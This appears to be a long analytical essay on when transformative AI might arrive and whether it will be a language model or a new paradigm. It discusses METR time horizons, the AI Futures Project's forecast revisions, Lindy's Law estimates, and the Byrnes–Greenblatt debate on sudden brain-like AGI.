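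Two of these settings, the required horizon and whether successive doublings get easier, are largely guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, asked whether a horizon of one month at 80 percent success would be enough, "Or do we need 100 years?" Lifland thinks doublings do get easier, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. He also thinks that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five.

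Some simple arithmetic shows what these guesses do. Start with a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, count 2,000 working hours to a year, and ignore changes in the growth of effective compute:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | 4 months at first, each doubling 10% faster than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | spring 2028 | spring 2027 | early 2027 |
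| One year | mid-2030 | mid-2028 | late 2027 |
| 100 years | spring 2034 | autumn 2030 | summer 2028 |

In the last column, all the doublings together take 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite, so the required horizon hardly affects the date. (These are 50 percent horizons, and the dates for 80 percent would be later.) The effect is even larger in the full model. Thomas Kwa found in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing the setting for how quickly doublings get easier could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

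A reader with a background in physics told the AI Futures Project that an infinite horizon makes no sense for a finite machine. He argued that an ordinary exponential would be enough, because an AI that reliably finished ten-year tasks would already exceed what an engineer does in a career. Kokotajlo defended the faster-than-exponential curve but agreed that an exponential with a lower requirement was a reasonable view, and the model allows for it. Cotra has a different worry, that few very long tasks are long in the way a one-hour debugging job is, since a team can divide most year-long projects into pieces of a few weeks. If that were always possible, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, though she thinks this probably won't fully work.

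The model's dates depend on architecture through the relationship between effective compute and the time horizon, which the modelers fitted to language models. It is not known where a new learning method would fall in that relationship. But the model does not rule one out, since most of its simulated progress comes from better software of an unspecified kind. Kokotajlo wondered whether to treat new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the slope. The model's dates are therefore close to F_L, but not purely F_L.

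### How the dates moved

With Lifland's median settings, the model behind AI 2027 dated the arrival of a superhuman coder (a somewhat higher bar than the Automated Coder) to January 2027, while the December 2025 version dated it to December 2031. About two of those five extra years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding. The old model had unintentionally ignored diminishing returns, and it also contained a bug. Three other changes added about a year each: slower growth in computing power and staff, accounting for the compute that experiments need, and revised estimates, mostly about the time horizon. The modelers said that these corrections had changed their views more than any new evidence about AI had.

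Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved back from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR's new task set and results for newer models. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80 percent success, from three years to one.

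By August the modelers wanted to depend less on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the target, one of which is revenue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

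They prefer the other, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The starting uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an internal survey, but they have reasons to be biased. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a starting uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and one of 1.04 gives spring 2030. Varying the time horizon produces a wider range of dates.

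| Median date for an Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. All three methods gave similar dates, which the modelers found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is only limited support for those dates, because the methods share the rest of the model and draw on the same few companies' products.

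These medians moved by years, first later and then earlier, while the forecasters kept extrapolating from the same kind of system. They revised their dates because of a bug fix, a changed doubling time, and an impression of one new model. Even a single forecast can span decades. In August, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070. Someone who is sure that language models are the way to transformative AI can hold any date in that range, so this belief is compatible with short timelines but doesn't imply them.

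### Whether the trend reaches the target

Sarma and colleagues distinguish whether progress will continue from whether it is "pointed at the right destination", two questions that are easy to confuse when looking at a rising trend line. The main objection to all these methods concerns the second question. Language models could keep improving at everything METR measures and still lack something that transformative AI requires, like the chess engines in Byrnes's example.

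METR's November update gives the objection some support. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America relates this to the limits of reinforcement learning on work that no computer can check, such as choosing a research direction. A coding trend could therefore reach its target on schedule while the rest of AI research still depends on people.

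Kokotajlo first replies that, over the past decade, progress has overcome one supposed limitation of deep learning after another. He takes two limitations seriously, in continual learning and in learning from little data, and would not be surprised if current systems had made only a small part of the progress needed to reach human level on either. But he doubts that automating AI research requires either ability. Lessons from all the copies of a model in use might make up for slow learning, and large stores of notes with regular retraining might substitute for continual learning.

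Kwa's simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33, does not use the time horizon, and excludes full automation of research, yet its median for 99 percent automation is late 2032. He thinks that for the date to fall after 2036, someone would have to slow AI deliberately or progress would have to stall, meaning that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, no architectural breakthrough comes, and companies find nothing new worth scaling. They have already found four things to scale: pretraining, human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and computing time spent while answering.

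The track record is good evidence against a skeptic who points to a particular test, because models usually go on to pass it. It is weaker evidence about abilities that nobody has managed to chart. Kwa also counts a new architecture among the things that could save the forecast, and so does Kokotajlo, since he expects paradigm shifts soon after AI begins to speed up research dramatically. These replies support the early date but not the belief that the system arriving then will be a language model.

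The modelers allow for the objection in their forecasts. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown errors and possible data shortages, and put his 90th percentile at 2085. Part of that long tail covers the possibility that language models never become transformative, rather than doing so slowly. If a different kind of system becomes transformative in 2060, no measurement of the language-model trend could have predicted that date.

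## From date to architecture: how long a new paradigm takes

Suppose we learned that transformative AI would arrive in 2029. If it were a kind of system nobody has invented yet, researchers would have about three years to find the method, make it work and scale it up, and companies would have to adopt it in the same period. The shortness of that time is the usual reason for setting F_N(t), the chance of arrival by date t if the system is not LLM-like, low for early dates.

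### Four delays

Discovery is the time until someone has the basic idea. Researchers then have to make the idea work, by finding the training tricks, data and software that let it beat older methods at some task. Scaling means funding and building the computers needed for a large version, then training it. Adoption begins when AI companies move staff and computing power to the new method. If the forecast is about effects on the world, adoption also includes the time businesses and governments take to start using the result.

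All four delays have to fit before the date. If each independently had a 60 percent chance of taking less than a year, the chance that all four did would be about 13 percent, though a quick stage can make up for a slow one. The stages can also overlap, and some may already be over. For example, a method published in 2023 has no discovery delay left, even if few people have read the paper.

### Three earlier advances

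| Advance | Main idea in print | Convincing result | Wide use | What most of the wait was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning for images | 1980s | 2010 to 2012 | after 2012 | computing power |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2020 (GPT-3) | 2022 (ChatGPT) | money and engineering for larger training runs |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 2017 to 2022 | September 2024 (OpenAI's o1) | 2025 | a good enough language model to start from |

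Deep learning rests on backpropagation, an algorithm that works out how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce that error. By 1989 a network trained this way could read handwritten zip codes. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) used the same "ancient algorithm" to set a record on the standard digit test, with an error rate of 0.35 percent. The best network trained for 114.5 hours on a graphics card, which ran the central calculations 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Training would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor, and about ten years on one from the late 1990s, which was at least 20 times slower. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) applied the approach to photographs, training a network with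 60 million parameters on 1.3 million images and clearly beating the previous best methods.

Some of the delay, though, was the time it took to discover better methods. An engineer who rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022 cut its errors by about 60 percent using later techniques and the original amount of data. Training would have taken about 12 days on the 1989 workstation instead of three, so people could have used the better methods at the time if they had known them. Doubt also contributed. One reason Cireşan and colleagues gave for the lack of published results on really big plain networks was that deep networks had not seemed to work better than shallow ones.

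Most of the transformer's delay was time spent scaling it up. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the Google paper that introduced the transformer, reports training its larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics chips, using about 2.3 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. Three years later, GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). That is about 14,000 times as many, and would have taken the 2017 machine 130 years. Google's PaLM, which came out in the same year as ChatGPT, used roughly eight times as many operations as GPT-3, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

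Cheaper chips explain little of this growth. Cireşan and colleagues put the improvement in computing power per euro at 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, or four- to eightfold in three years. Most of the 14,000-fold increase therefore came from companies spending more and learning to train on many chips at once. They could have done this sooner if they had been sure it would work. Discovery also took up some of the five years, since ChatGPT depended on training with human feedback as well as on scale.

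Reinforcement learning for reasoning spread fastest. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program checks which are correct. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0, A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

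Most of the techniques used to build reasoning models already existed. OpenAI had published a suitable reinforcement learning algorithm in 2017, and in 2022 researchers had shown that language models do better when they write out their reasoning. DeepSeek's algorithm, from 2024, simplified the 2017 one. After o1 appeared in September 2024, DeepSeek had released a preview of its own reasoning model by November, according to the references in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025). By May 2025, several other groups had published replications, which *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares.

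The method had lacked a strong enough starting model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) explains that DeepSeek started from a model with 671 billion parameters. When DeepSeek applied the method to a model with 32 billion, the AIME score reached only 47.0 percent, compared with the 71.0 percent it first reported for the large one. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists a group that improved the training recipe and got 60.4 percent from the same small model. Better methods thus closed more than half of a gap that had seemed to come from model size.

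Getting from the main idea to a convincing result took more than 20 years for images, three for the transformer, and about two for reasoning, counting from 2022. AI research may have become faster because it has more people, money and computers. Or the later advances may have been quicker because they changed less. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, for example, extended language models, so it wasn't a new paradigm. Three cases are too few to show which explanation is right, and the two lead to very different expectations of how long a method that departs from language models would take.

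### Alexander's three and five years

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander grants the skeptics that AGI needs a new paradigm, then estimates how long one would take to arrive. He first considers how different the new system would have to be. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too, because it seems a reasonable way to implement the brain's learning algorithms on a computer. If the field went wrong at the transformer, as skeptics usually hold, AGI would need one more advance about as big as the transformer, or at most one as big as modern deep learning. The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote in May 2026, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010.

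To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will go on for about as long as it already has. He explains the rule in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with a walker who finds two geysers and knows only that one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. The second will probably erupt within the hour, but the first probably won't, because that would mean the walker had arrived at the very end of an enormously long cycle.

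The exact rule follows from assuming that we are looking at a random moment in the gap between two events. Let u be the fraction of the gap that has passed, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If t years have passed, the whole gap is t/u years long. The remaining wait is longer than s years if t/u is greater than t + s, which means that u is less than t/(t + s). Since u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,

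P(wait longer than s) = t / (t + s)

For the geyser that erupted ten minutes ago, the chance of waiting more than another hour is 10/70, so it has an 86 percent chance of erupting within the hour. The median wait is s = t, where the formula equals one half. The wait has a 25 percent chance of ending by s = t/3, where the formula equals three quarters. Another advance like the transformer therefore has a 25 percent chance of arriving within three years, and another like deep learning within a little over five (16/3). Alexander points out that people who expect language models to reach AGI give about the same number of years.

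He expects the wait to be shorter than the rule implies. Ideas may get harder to find, but fields also attract more researchers, and he thinks the two effects usually cancel out. The number of AI researchers has recently grown faster than in any earlier science, and AI systems will increasingly contribute too.

Alexander also expects the later delays to be short, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which companies have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly provide enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

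He also doesn't expect the search for a new paradigm to take long. In the past, he argues, new paradigms allowed scaling to continue when an old one stopped turning scale into results efficiently. Language models still turn scale into results efficiently, so companies have little reason to take risks on anything else. If that changes, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out proposals they already have. Progress would then resume where language models left off and at the same rate. He concludes that the best forecast of AI progress is to extend the language-model trend, even for someone who thinks language models will fail.

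### What the argument depends on

The rule's answer depends heavily on which past event we count from:

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | Even chance within | 25% chance of waiting more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
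| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

All four events are on Alexander's list of landmarks. The multi-layer perceptron is the basic many-layered network, and someone who thinks AGI will need something other than deep learning should count from about the date of that landmark. If the rule justifies a 25 percent chance of another transformer within three years, it also justifies the 25 percent chance in the last column that none comes before 2053. Alexander calls the rule "a useful upper bound" on the wait, but its long tail makes the bound weak.

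There is also a bias in the other direction, because we recognize paradigms late. In 2018 few people would have put the transformer on such a list, and a list made in 2026 would likewise leave out any important method from 2024 that has yet to impress anyone. The time since the last real advance may therefore be less than nine years.

The sample is also tiny. The field took 43 years, from 1967 to 2010, to produce another advance on this scale, and then only seven to produce the next. If we count two such advances in the 16 years since 2010 and assume a constant rate, the chance of another within three years is 31 percent. If we count three in the 59 years since 1967, the chance is 14 percent. Alexander recommends Lindy's Law only for "conditions of true ignorance". When he applies the same formula to the language-model trend, he asks what such a distribution even means for AI and says he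 doesn't know.

A bigger problem is that a new paradigm may not be enough for AGI. If language models can't become AGI, then none of the six landmarks on Alexander's list has been enough. A crude rule for estimating the chance of a first success after n failures is 1/(n + 2), which gives one in eight for the seventh. A 25 percent chance of a new paradigm within three years would then mean only about a 3 percent chance of one that is enough. This estimate is too low, because each advance builds on earlier ones and may leave less to do. But Alexander can answer the skeptic with his 25 percent only if AGI needs just one more big idea.

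His claim about computing power is easier to defend. In the 2025 discussion of Byrnes's essay, a commenter who appears to be Greenblatt noted that about 3 × 10^23 operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, then cost roughly $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. GPT-3 took almost exactly this many to train. Many more groups can therefore run experiments at this scale than could in 2020, which should shorten the time needed both to make a new method work and to scale it.

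But a brain may perform far more operations than that. A common estimate is 10^18 per second, or about 10^27 over 30 years. At the commenter's prices, one training run of that size would cost around $600 million, which a leading AI company could afford but researchers with an unproven idea could not.

Existing computers also suit some methods better than others. A recurrent network, the main earlier design for text, has to process a sequence one position at a time, while a transformer layer handles all positions at once. *Attention Is All You Need* gives this as one reason for the design, and it largely explains why transformers run so well on graphics chips. A new method that needed many small steps in strict order could not make full use of the data centers companies have built for language models.

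The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that confusion would last only a few months. The release of o1 is only a weak precedent for such a quick switch, because o1 extended a language model, and adopting a new paradigm would mean abandoning far more work. Quick tests can also reject the right method. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, records that DeepSeek abandoned two other approaches before its method worked. It also reports that the 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0 percent after reinforcement learning, but 72.6 percent when simply trained on the large model's answers. A company that had tested reinforcement learning only at the smaller size might well have dropped it. Deep networks had looked unpromising for the same reason until someone trained large ones.

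Companies might also never see progress stall. If Byrnes is right that language models can keep improving while lacking something essential, scaling will go on producing better results and sales, and nothing will force companies to look at their stock of alternatives. Start-ups such as Ineffable Intelligence are pursuing other methods, but with much less computing power.

Progress doesn't always resume at the old rate, either. Alexander himself gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose as propellers gave way to jets and jets to faster engines, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers per hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. AI companies have a far stronger incentive to continue, at least while investors still believe in them.

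### The seven-year dispute

In October 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1 percent. The writer argued that language models would not scale to AGI, and that even if someone soon discovered a better paradigm, it was "extremely unlikely" to go from conception to a working AGI in seven years. The writer defined AGI strictly, as a system that matches people in reliability, originality and how little data it needs to learn something.

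Byrnes, who agrees that language models will not become AGI, objected to the seven years. He argued that anyone in 2018 would have called the coming rise of language models extremely unlikely. At that time, the paradigm consisted of little more than a paper or two, and the best AI couldn't pass an eighth-grade science test. Within seven years, the paradigm had 40,000 papers and hundreds of billions of dollars behind it, and its models could handle doctoral exams in every field and problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes thought the next paradigm could develop even faster, because researchers now have much more computing power, better software and many experts in running large training jobs.

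Another reader doubted that all of this would carry over, since companies have tuned so much of it for current models. Byrnes replied that some would and some wouldn't, and that deep learning had likewise benefited from tools for distributing work across many computers, which people had built for other purposes.

The original writer answered that language models had not become AGI in those seven years. Even people with short timelines expected them to need another two to seven, for a total of nine to 14 years from first demonstration to AGI. Backpropagation took longer, about four decades, to produce the breakthrough in image recognition. LeCun, who published a plan for human-level AI in 2022, said in 2024 that carrying it out would take at least a decade and "probably much more". Byrnes countered with the example of Wilbur Wright, who once guessed that powered flight was 50 years away and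 flew two years later.

The two were partly estimating different periods. Byrnes agreed that a line of research takes much longer than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to superintelligence, but that paper may already be ten years old. He disputed only how long the last part takes, after the method begins to impress people, because he thinks very little research would remain by then. He also said he wouldn't have replied if the writer had put the chance below 20 percent instead of below 0.1 percent. The writer conceded that "extremely unlikely" was an intuition from watching the field, not a calculation.

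Byrnes's comparison succeeds as an argument against a probability near zero, because it shows that an obscure method can change AI beyond recognition in seven years. But it cannot show that seven years is enough to reach AGI, because its only example is a paradigm that neither of them expects to lead to AGI.

### How far the delays lower F_N

Alexander's rule gives rough values for F_N if we add the delays after discovery. The following table counts from mid-2026 and shows the chance that a new method arrives early enough to produce transformative AI by the end of 2030 or 2035.

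| Years from discovery to transformative AI | By 2030, transformer-sized advance | By 2030, deep-learning-sized | By 2035, transformer-sized | By 2035, deep-learning-sized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discovery alone) | 33% | 22% | 51% | 37% |
| 2 (as for reasoning) | 22% | 14% | 45% | 32% |
| 5 (as for the transformer) | 0% | 0% | 33% | 22% |
| 7 (as in the forum dispute) | 0% | 0% | 22% | 14% |

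These figures assume that the new method is sufficient. If there is only a 50 percent chance that it is, the figures halve, although a second new method might arrive in time. With a two-year delay, F_N is then 7 to 11 percent for 2030 and 16 to 23 percent for 2035. The 2035 range is close to the limit suggested by the commenter who priced a lifetime of computing. That commenter thought that cheap computing and growing investment should not, on their own, put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25 percent.

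So the delay argument is strong for 2030 and much weaker for 2035. In the earlier invented example, F_L is 0.6 for 2030 and 0.8 for 2035. With those values, arrival by 2030 multiplies the odds on a language model by 5 to 9, and arrival by 2035 multiplies them by 3.5 to 5. With a five-year delay, the factor for 2035 would be 5 to 7, and according to the table no alternative could arrive by 2030.

That last result holds only for methods still to be discovered. With a five-year delay, a different kind of system could arrive by the end of 2030 if its central idea was published by the end of 2025. A forecaster who gives this a 10 percent chance has an F_N of 10 percent for 2030, whatever Lindy's Law implies about future discoveries. Anyone who expects a new paradigm to produce transformative AI by then is therefore relying mainly on work that has already been published.

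## A new architecture could come soon, and language models could take long

Some people expect a new paradigm within about ten years. Others think language models are enough for transformative AI but expect it to take decades. The table below counts any forecast date up to the end of 2035 as early.

Sarma and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would perform like Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. The LessWrong post *beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) takes a rarer position. It doubts that transformers will ever be transformative but still puts transformative AI 2 to 10 years away, with more of the probability on the near end, because language models will speed up the search for something better. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology", are among those who expect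 slow adoption.

| | LLM-like | Not LLM-like |
|---|---|---|
| **Early (by 2035)** | Amodei: 2027 or early 2028. Kokotajlo: November 2027, and Lifland: January 2030, both for an Automated Coder | *beliefs and position mid 2026*: 2028 to 2036, more likely sooner |
| **Late (after 2035)** | Economic skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor: 2040s or later, for effects on the economy | Byrnes: about 2031 to 2051. LeCun: perhaps a decade from 2024, perhaps much longer |

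The dates refer to different events. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast when AI will take over coding, and Kokotajlo expects new paradigms soon after that. Sarma and colleagues give one date for the economic skeptics as a group, though its members disagree about when the technology itself will arrive. LeCun is close to the line, and his date is the oldest here. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes many experts switching in early 2026 to much earlier dates.

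Byrnes has made the most detailed case that a new kind of AI could arrive with almost no warning, yet the middle of his range is around 2041.

### Why a new paradigm might arrive suddenly

Byrnes's 2025 essay starts with the example of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year without outside help. People can do this, but he thinks language models never will. One reader called this an insane standard for AGI because hardly any human could meet it. Byrnes replied that he meant it as an example of how far AI still has to go, not as a definition.

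Some humans manage it, so some algorithm can, and Byrnes thinks the algorithm is fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's outer sheet, consists of about 100 million repeats of much the same six-layered unit, which starts out random and learns. Its plan has to fit into about 25,000 genes, along with the plans for the rest of the body. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one design. Nobody knows how the design works, but in *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes still expected someone to eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar.

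He then compares how the two kinds of system gain ability. A language model that sees people write a certain thing in a certain context learns to write it in that context too. Byrnes attributes nearly all of its power to this imitation, which produces a lot of ability quickly but runs out where human knowledge does. People learn differently. Someone who hears a baffling remark says "huh?" and doesn't start repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, while a language model trained on text without grammar would never produce any. (A reader cited a 2017 experiment in which AI agents, starting from nothing, came to exchange symbols with interpretable meanings. But those agents learned by acting together in a shared environment, not by predicting text, so the experiment doesn't contradict him.)

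A brain-like system would therefore have to learn from scratch, without a head start from human writing, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. For most of that time, language models would be better at everything people pay for, so the system would attract little money or attention. To do something impressive that language models couldn't, it would already need to be able to use language and work out new things for itself. Byrnes argues that any missing piece that could keep it from superintelligence would have stopped it before that point.

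He guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research would then remain, compared with the millions he finds in the AI 2027 scenario. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit for how long this stage would take. At the lower limit, a single training run would pass both points within a week.

If AGI came from a new architecture, anyone watching for it would see very little beforehand, because time horizons, revenue and data-center construction all track language models. Byrnes compares the new method, as it would look shortly before superintelligence, to probabilistic programming today. Probabilistic programming has some enthusiasts and a few niche uses, but most people ignore it.

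Developers also wouldn't need a giant computer that others would notice. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system from scratch will take less than a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A thousandth of that is about a sixteenth of what GPT-3 took, and would cost around $13,000 at 2025 prices. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train a human-level system.

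This is the weakest number in the argument because it depends on his views about what the brain computes, and the rough figure of 3 × 10^23 operations for a human lifetime is 15 times higher.

The argument so far concerns how suddenly a new paradigm would arrive. Byrnes relies on looser considerations to estimate when. He doesn't rule out 2030, because language models rose so rapidly, but given where researchers are now, he doubts that the new paradigm will arrive in under five years. In 2026 he repeated his estimate of 5 to 25 years and added that it could take more or less time. If we spread the probability evenly over that range, the chance of arrival by the end of 2035 is 22 percent. Alexander's rule gave about the same chance, assuming a two-year delay and even odds that the new method is enough.

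To get an early date, a forecaster needs a further assumption. One is that language models will help, as the LessWrong author expects. Another is that the decisive work is already well advanced in an obscure part of the field. If Byrnes is right, outsiders couldn't tell, so the lack of visible progress today is only weak evidence against a new paradigm in the early 2030s.

### Greenblatt's replies

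Byrnes argues that a much more powerful method could exist even though no one has found it yet. He concedes that hugely profitable inventions rarely arrive long after they became possible, but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He says that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find, and that a simple core of intelligence could be just as slow to discover.

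Another reader noted that several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that progress comes from scale rather than cleverer designs. Someone replied that these designs may all share the same flaw.

Greenblatt, who gave 65 percent to language models as the route to an AGI before 2035, wrote the most detailed response. He expects a weaker version of any new paradigm to come first. Developers would probably combine it with language models, so its early gains would blend into existing trends. He also doubts that a paradigm with a simple core would be quick to develop. He wrote that one could explain the core of modern language models in 30 pages, but getting from there to today's systems still took years.

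Another commenter supported him by arguing that evolution proceeds by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's method must consist of many parts that help on their own. A third compared copying the brain to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the engine through cruder ones that worked, but the copy might not run until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered that half-finished versions will certainly exist, but they won't do anything impressive that language models can't already do.

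The two also disagreed about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers can add it to almost any method, and that an early brain-like system would do better after an enormous amount of training on the best human data. This would make weak versions useful sooner and progress more gradual. Byrnes asked him to imagine a module in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever she hears Bob say. Byrnes expects the module would hinder her understanding, unlike the separate and useful skill of predicting what Bob would say. If combining imitation with a brain-like method produced nothing better than a language model, Byrnes's claim would still stand, because it covers only the period after a system surpasses language models. Greenblatt replied that it doesn't matter whether the brain's own method can use imitation, as long as developers can find some way to benefit from the data.

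In a 2026 follow-up, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes conceded that someone might get a language model to keep learning by running its training procedure in a loop. He argued that the learning would then come from the loop, not from imitation.

Greenblatt's point about computing power is harder to answer. He expects the first useful version to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain and to take a while to improve. He thinks someone with a much bigger cluster would train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. If a human lifetime takes 3 × 10^23 operations, a thousand times that many would cost about $200 million at 2025 prices. Only a well-funded company could pay for that, and other people would probably notice the results.

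They argued about Go as well. Byrnes had used AlphaZero to show that a program that can reach the level of a skilled human needs little extra work to go far beyond it. Greenblatt pointed out that Go and chess programs as a group took many years to pass through the human range. He also estimated the extra computing power. Suppose a skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds r standard deviations, covering the difference takes

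10^(5.5/r)

times as much computing power. Greenblatt put r at 2 to 4 for AlphaZero, which works out to between 24 and 560 times as much (he rounded this to between 30 and 300). For AI that is just matching top human experts, he expects an r of about 1.2, which makes it roughly 38,000 times. He could also imagine an r of 4 to 6 at the point of AGI, in which case progress would race through the human range in months or even weeks.

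Byrnes answered that language models are like the older Go programs, which spent years getting fairly good, and that the new paradigm is like AlphaGo and its successors, which then overtook them with a different method. Greenblatt partly accepted the comparison but thought it supported his own view. It would mean that language models automate much human work first, and that a new method then takes a year or two to beat the best humans, using vast computing resources rather than a few people with a gaming GPU.

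So even if Greenblatt is right, a new paradigm could come early. He disputes that it would come without warning or on a small budget. He gave about a 3 percent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips would go from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, but Byrnes's scenario allows up to two years. His more relevant estimate is a 10 percent chance that AI will suddenly jump ahead by at least two years of normal progress before it fully automates AI research.

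Greenblatt also treated the huge investment in AI as about 2-to-1 evidence for gradual progress, which would lower a 50% probability of a sudden arrival to about 33%. Byrnes had rejected this kind of inference in an earlier exchange. He said his belief in a sudden arrival has no more bearing on language-model revenue than his belief in plate tectonics does.

### Money for other kinds of AI

Investors have started to fund alternatives to language models on a larger scale. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMI, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised $1 billion in seed funding, while *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) gives the figure as $1.03 billion. AMI is building "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves by observing it, because LeCun considers language models a dead end. Tech Times also mentions preprints from his circle that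 support the training method but show that current models remain brittle.

Firms that supply computing power for language models have backed similar companies. Amazon and the investment arms of the chip makers Nvidia and AMD joined a €267 million round for the start-up Odyssey ML, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). In September World Labs (2026), led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, announced that it had agreed to join AMD, where Li will become chief scientist. Much of the interest comes from robotics, as ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) suggests.

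These sums are small compared with the AI infrastructure spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, which Sarma and colleagues put at more than $300 billion a year. AMI's round is about a third of one percent of that, but at 2025 prices it would pay for about 5,000 training runs the size of GPT-3's. A company with that budget can test many ideas at moderate scale, which shortens the time it takes to get a method to work.

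The money raises F_N a little, but it doesn't make Byrnes's scenario more likely. World models mostly stay within deep learning, and some are much like language models trained on video. Byrnes's scenario also involves an obscure group, while AMI has a billion dollars and a famous founder. LeCun, who knows AMI's plan best, gives an estimate that falls in the late row of the table.

### Language models that are good enough, and a slow transformation

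On the opposite view, language models will be able to do most intellectual work, perhaps soon, but the world will take a long time to reorganize around them. Transformative AI, defined by its effects, would then arrive in the 2040s or later. Sarma and colleagues give several reasons for the delay. Regulators have to approve new uses, and somebody has to be liable when they go wrong. Factories, power lines and robots take years to build. Workers and voters may resist. Companies also have to change how they work, which can lower measured productivity before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

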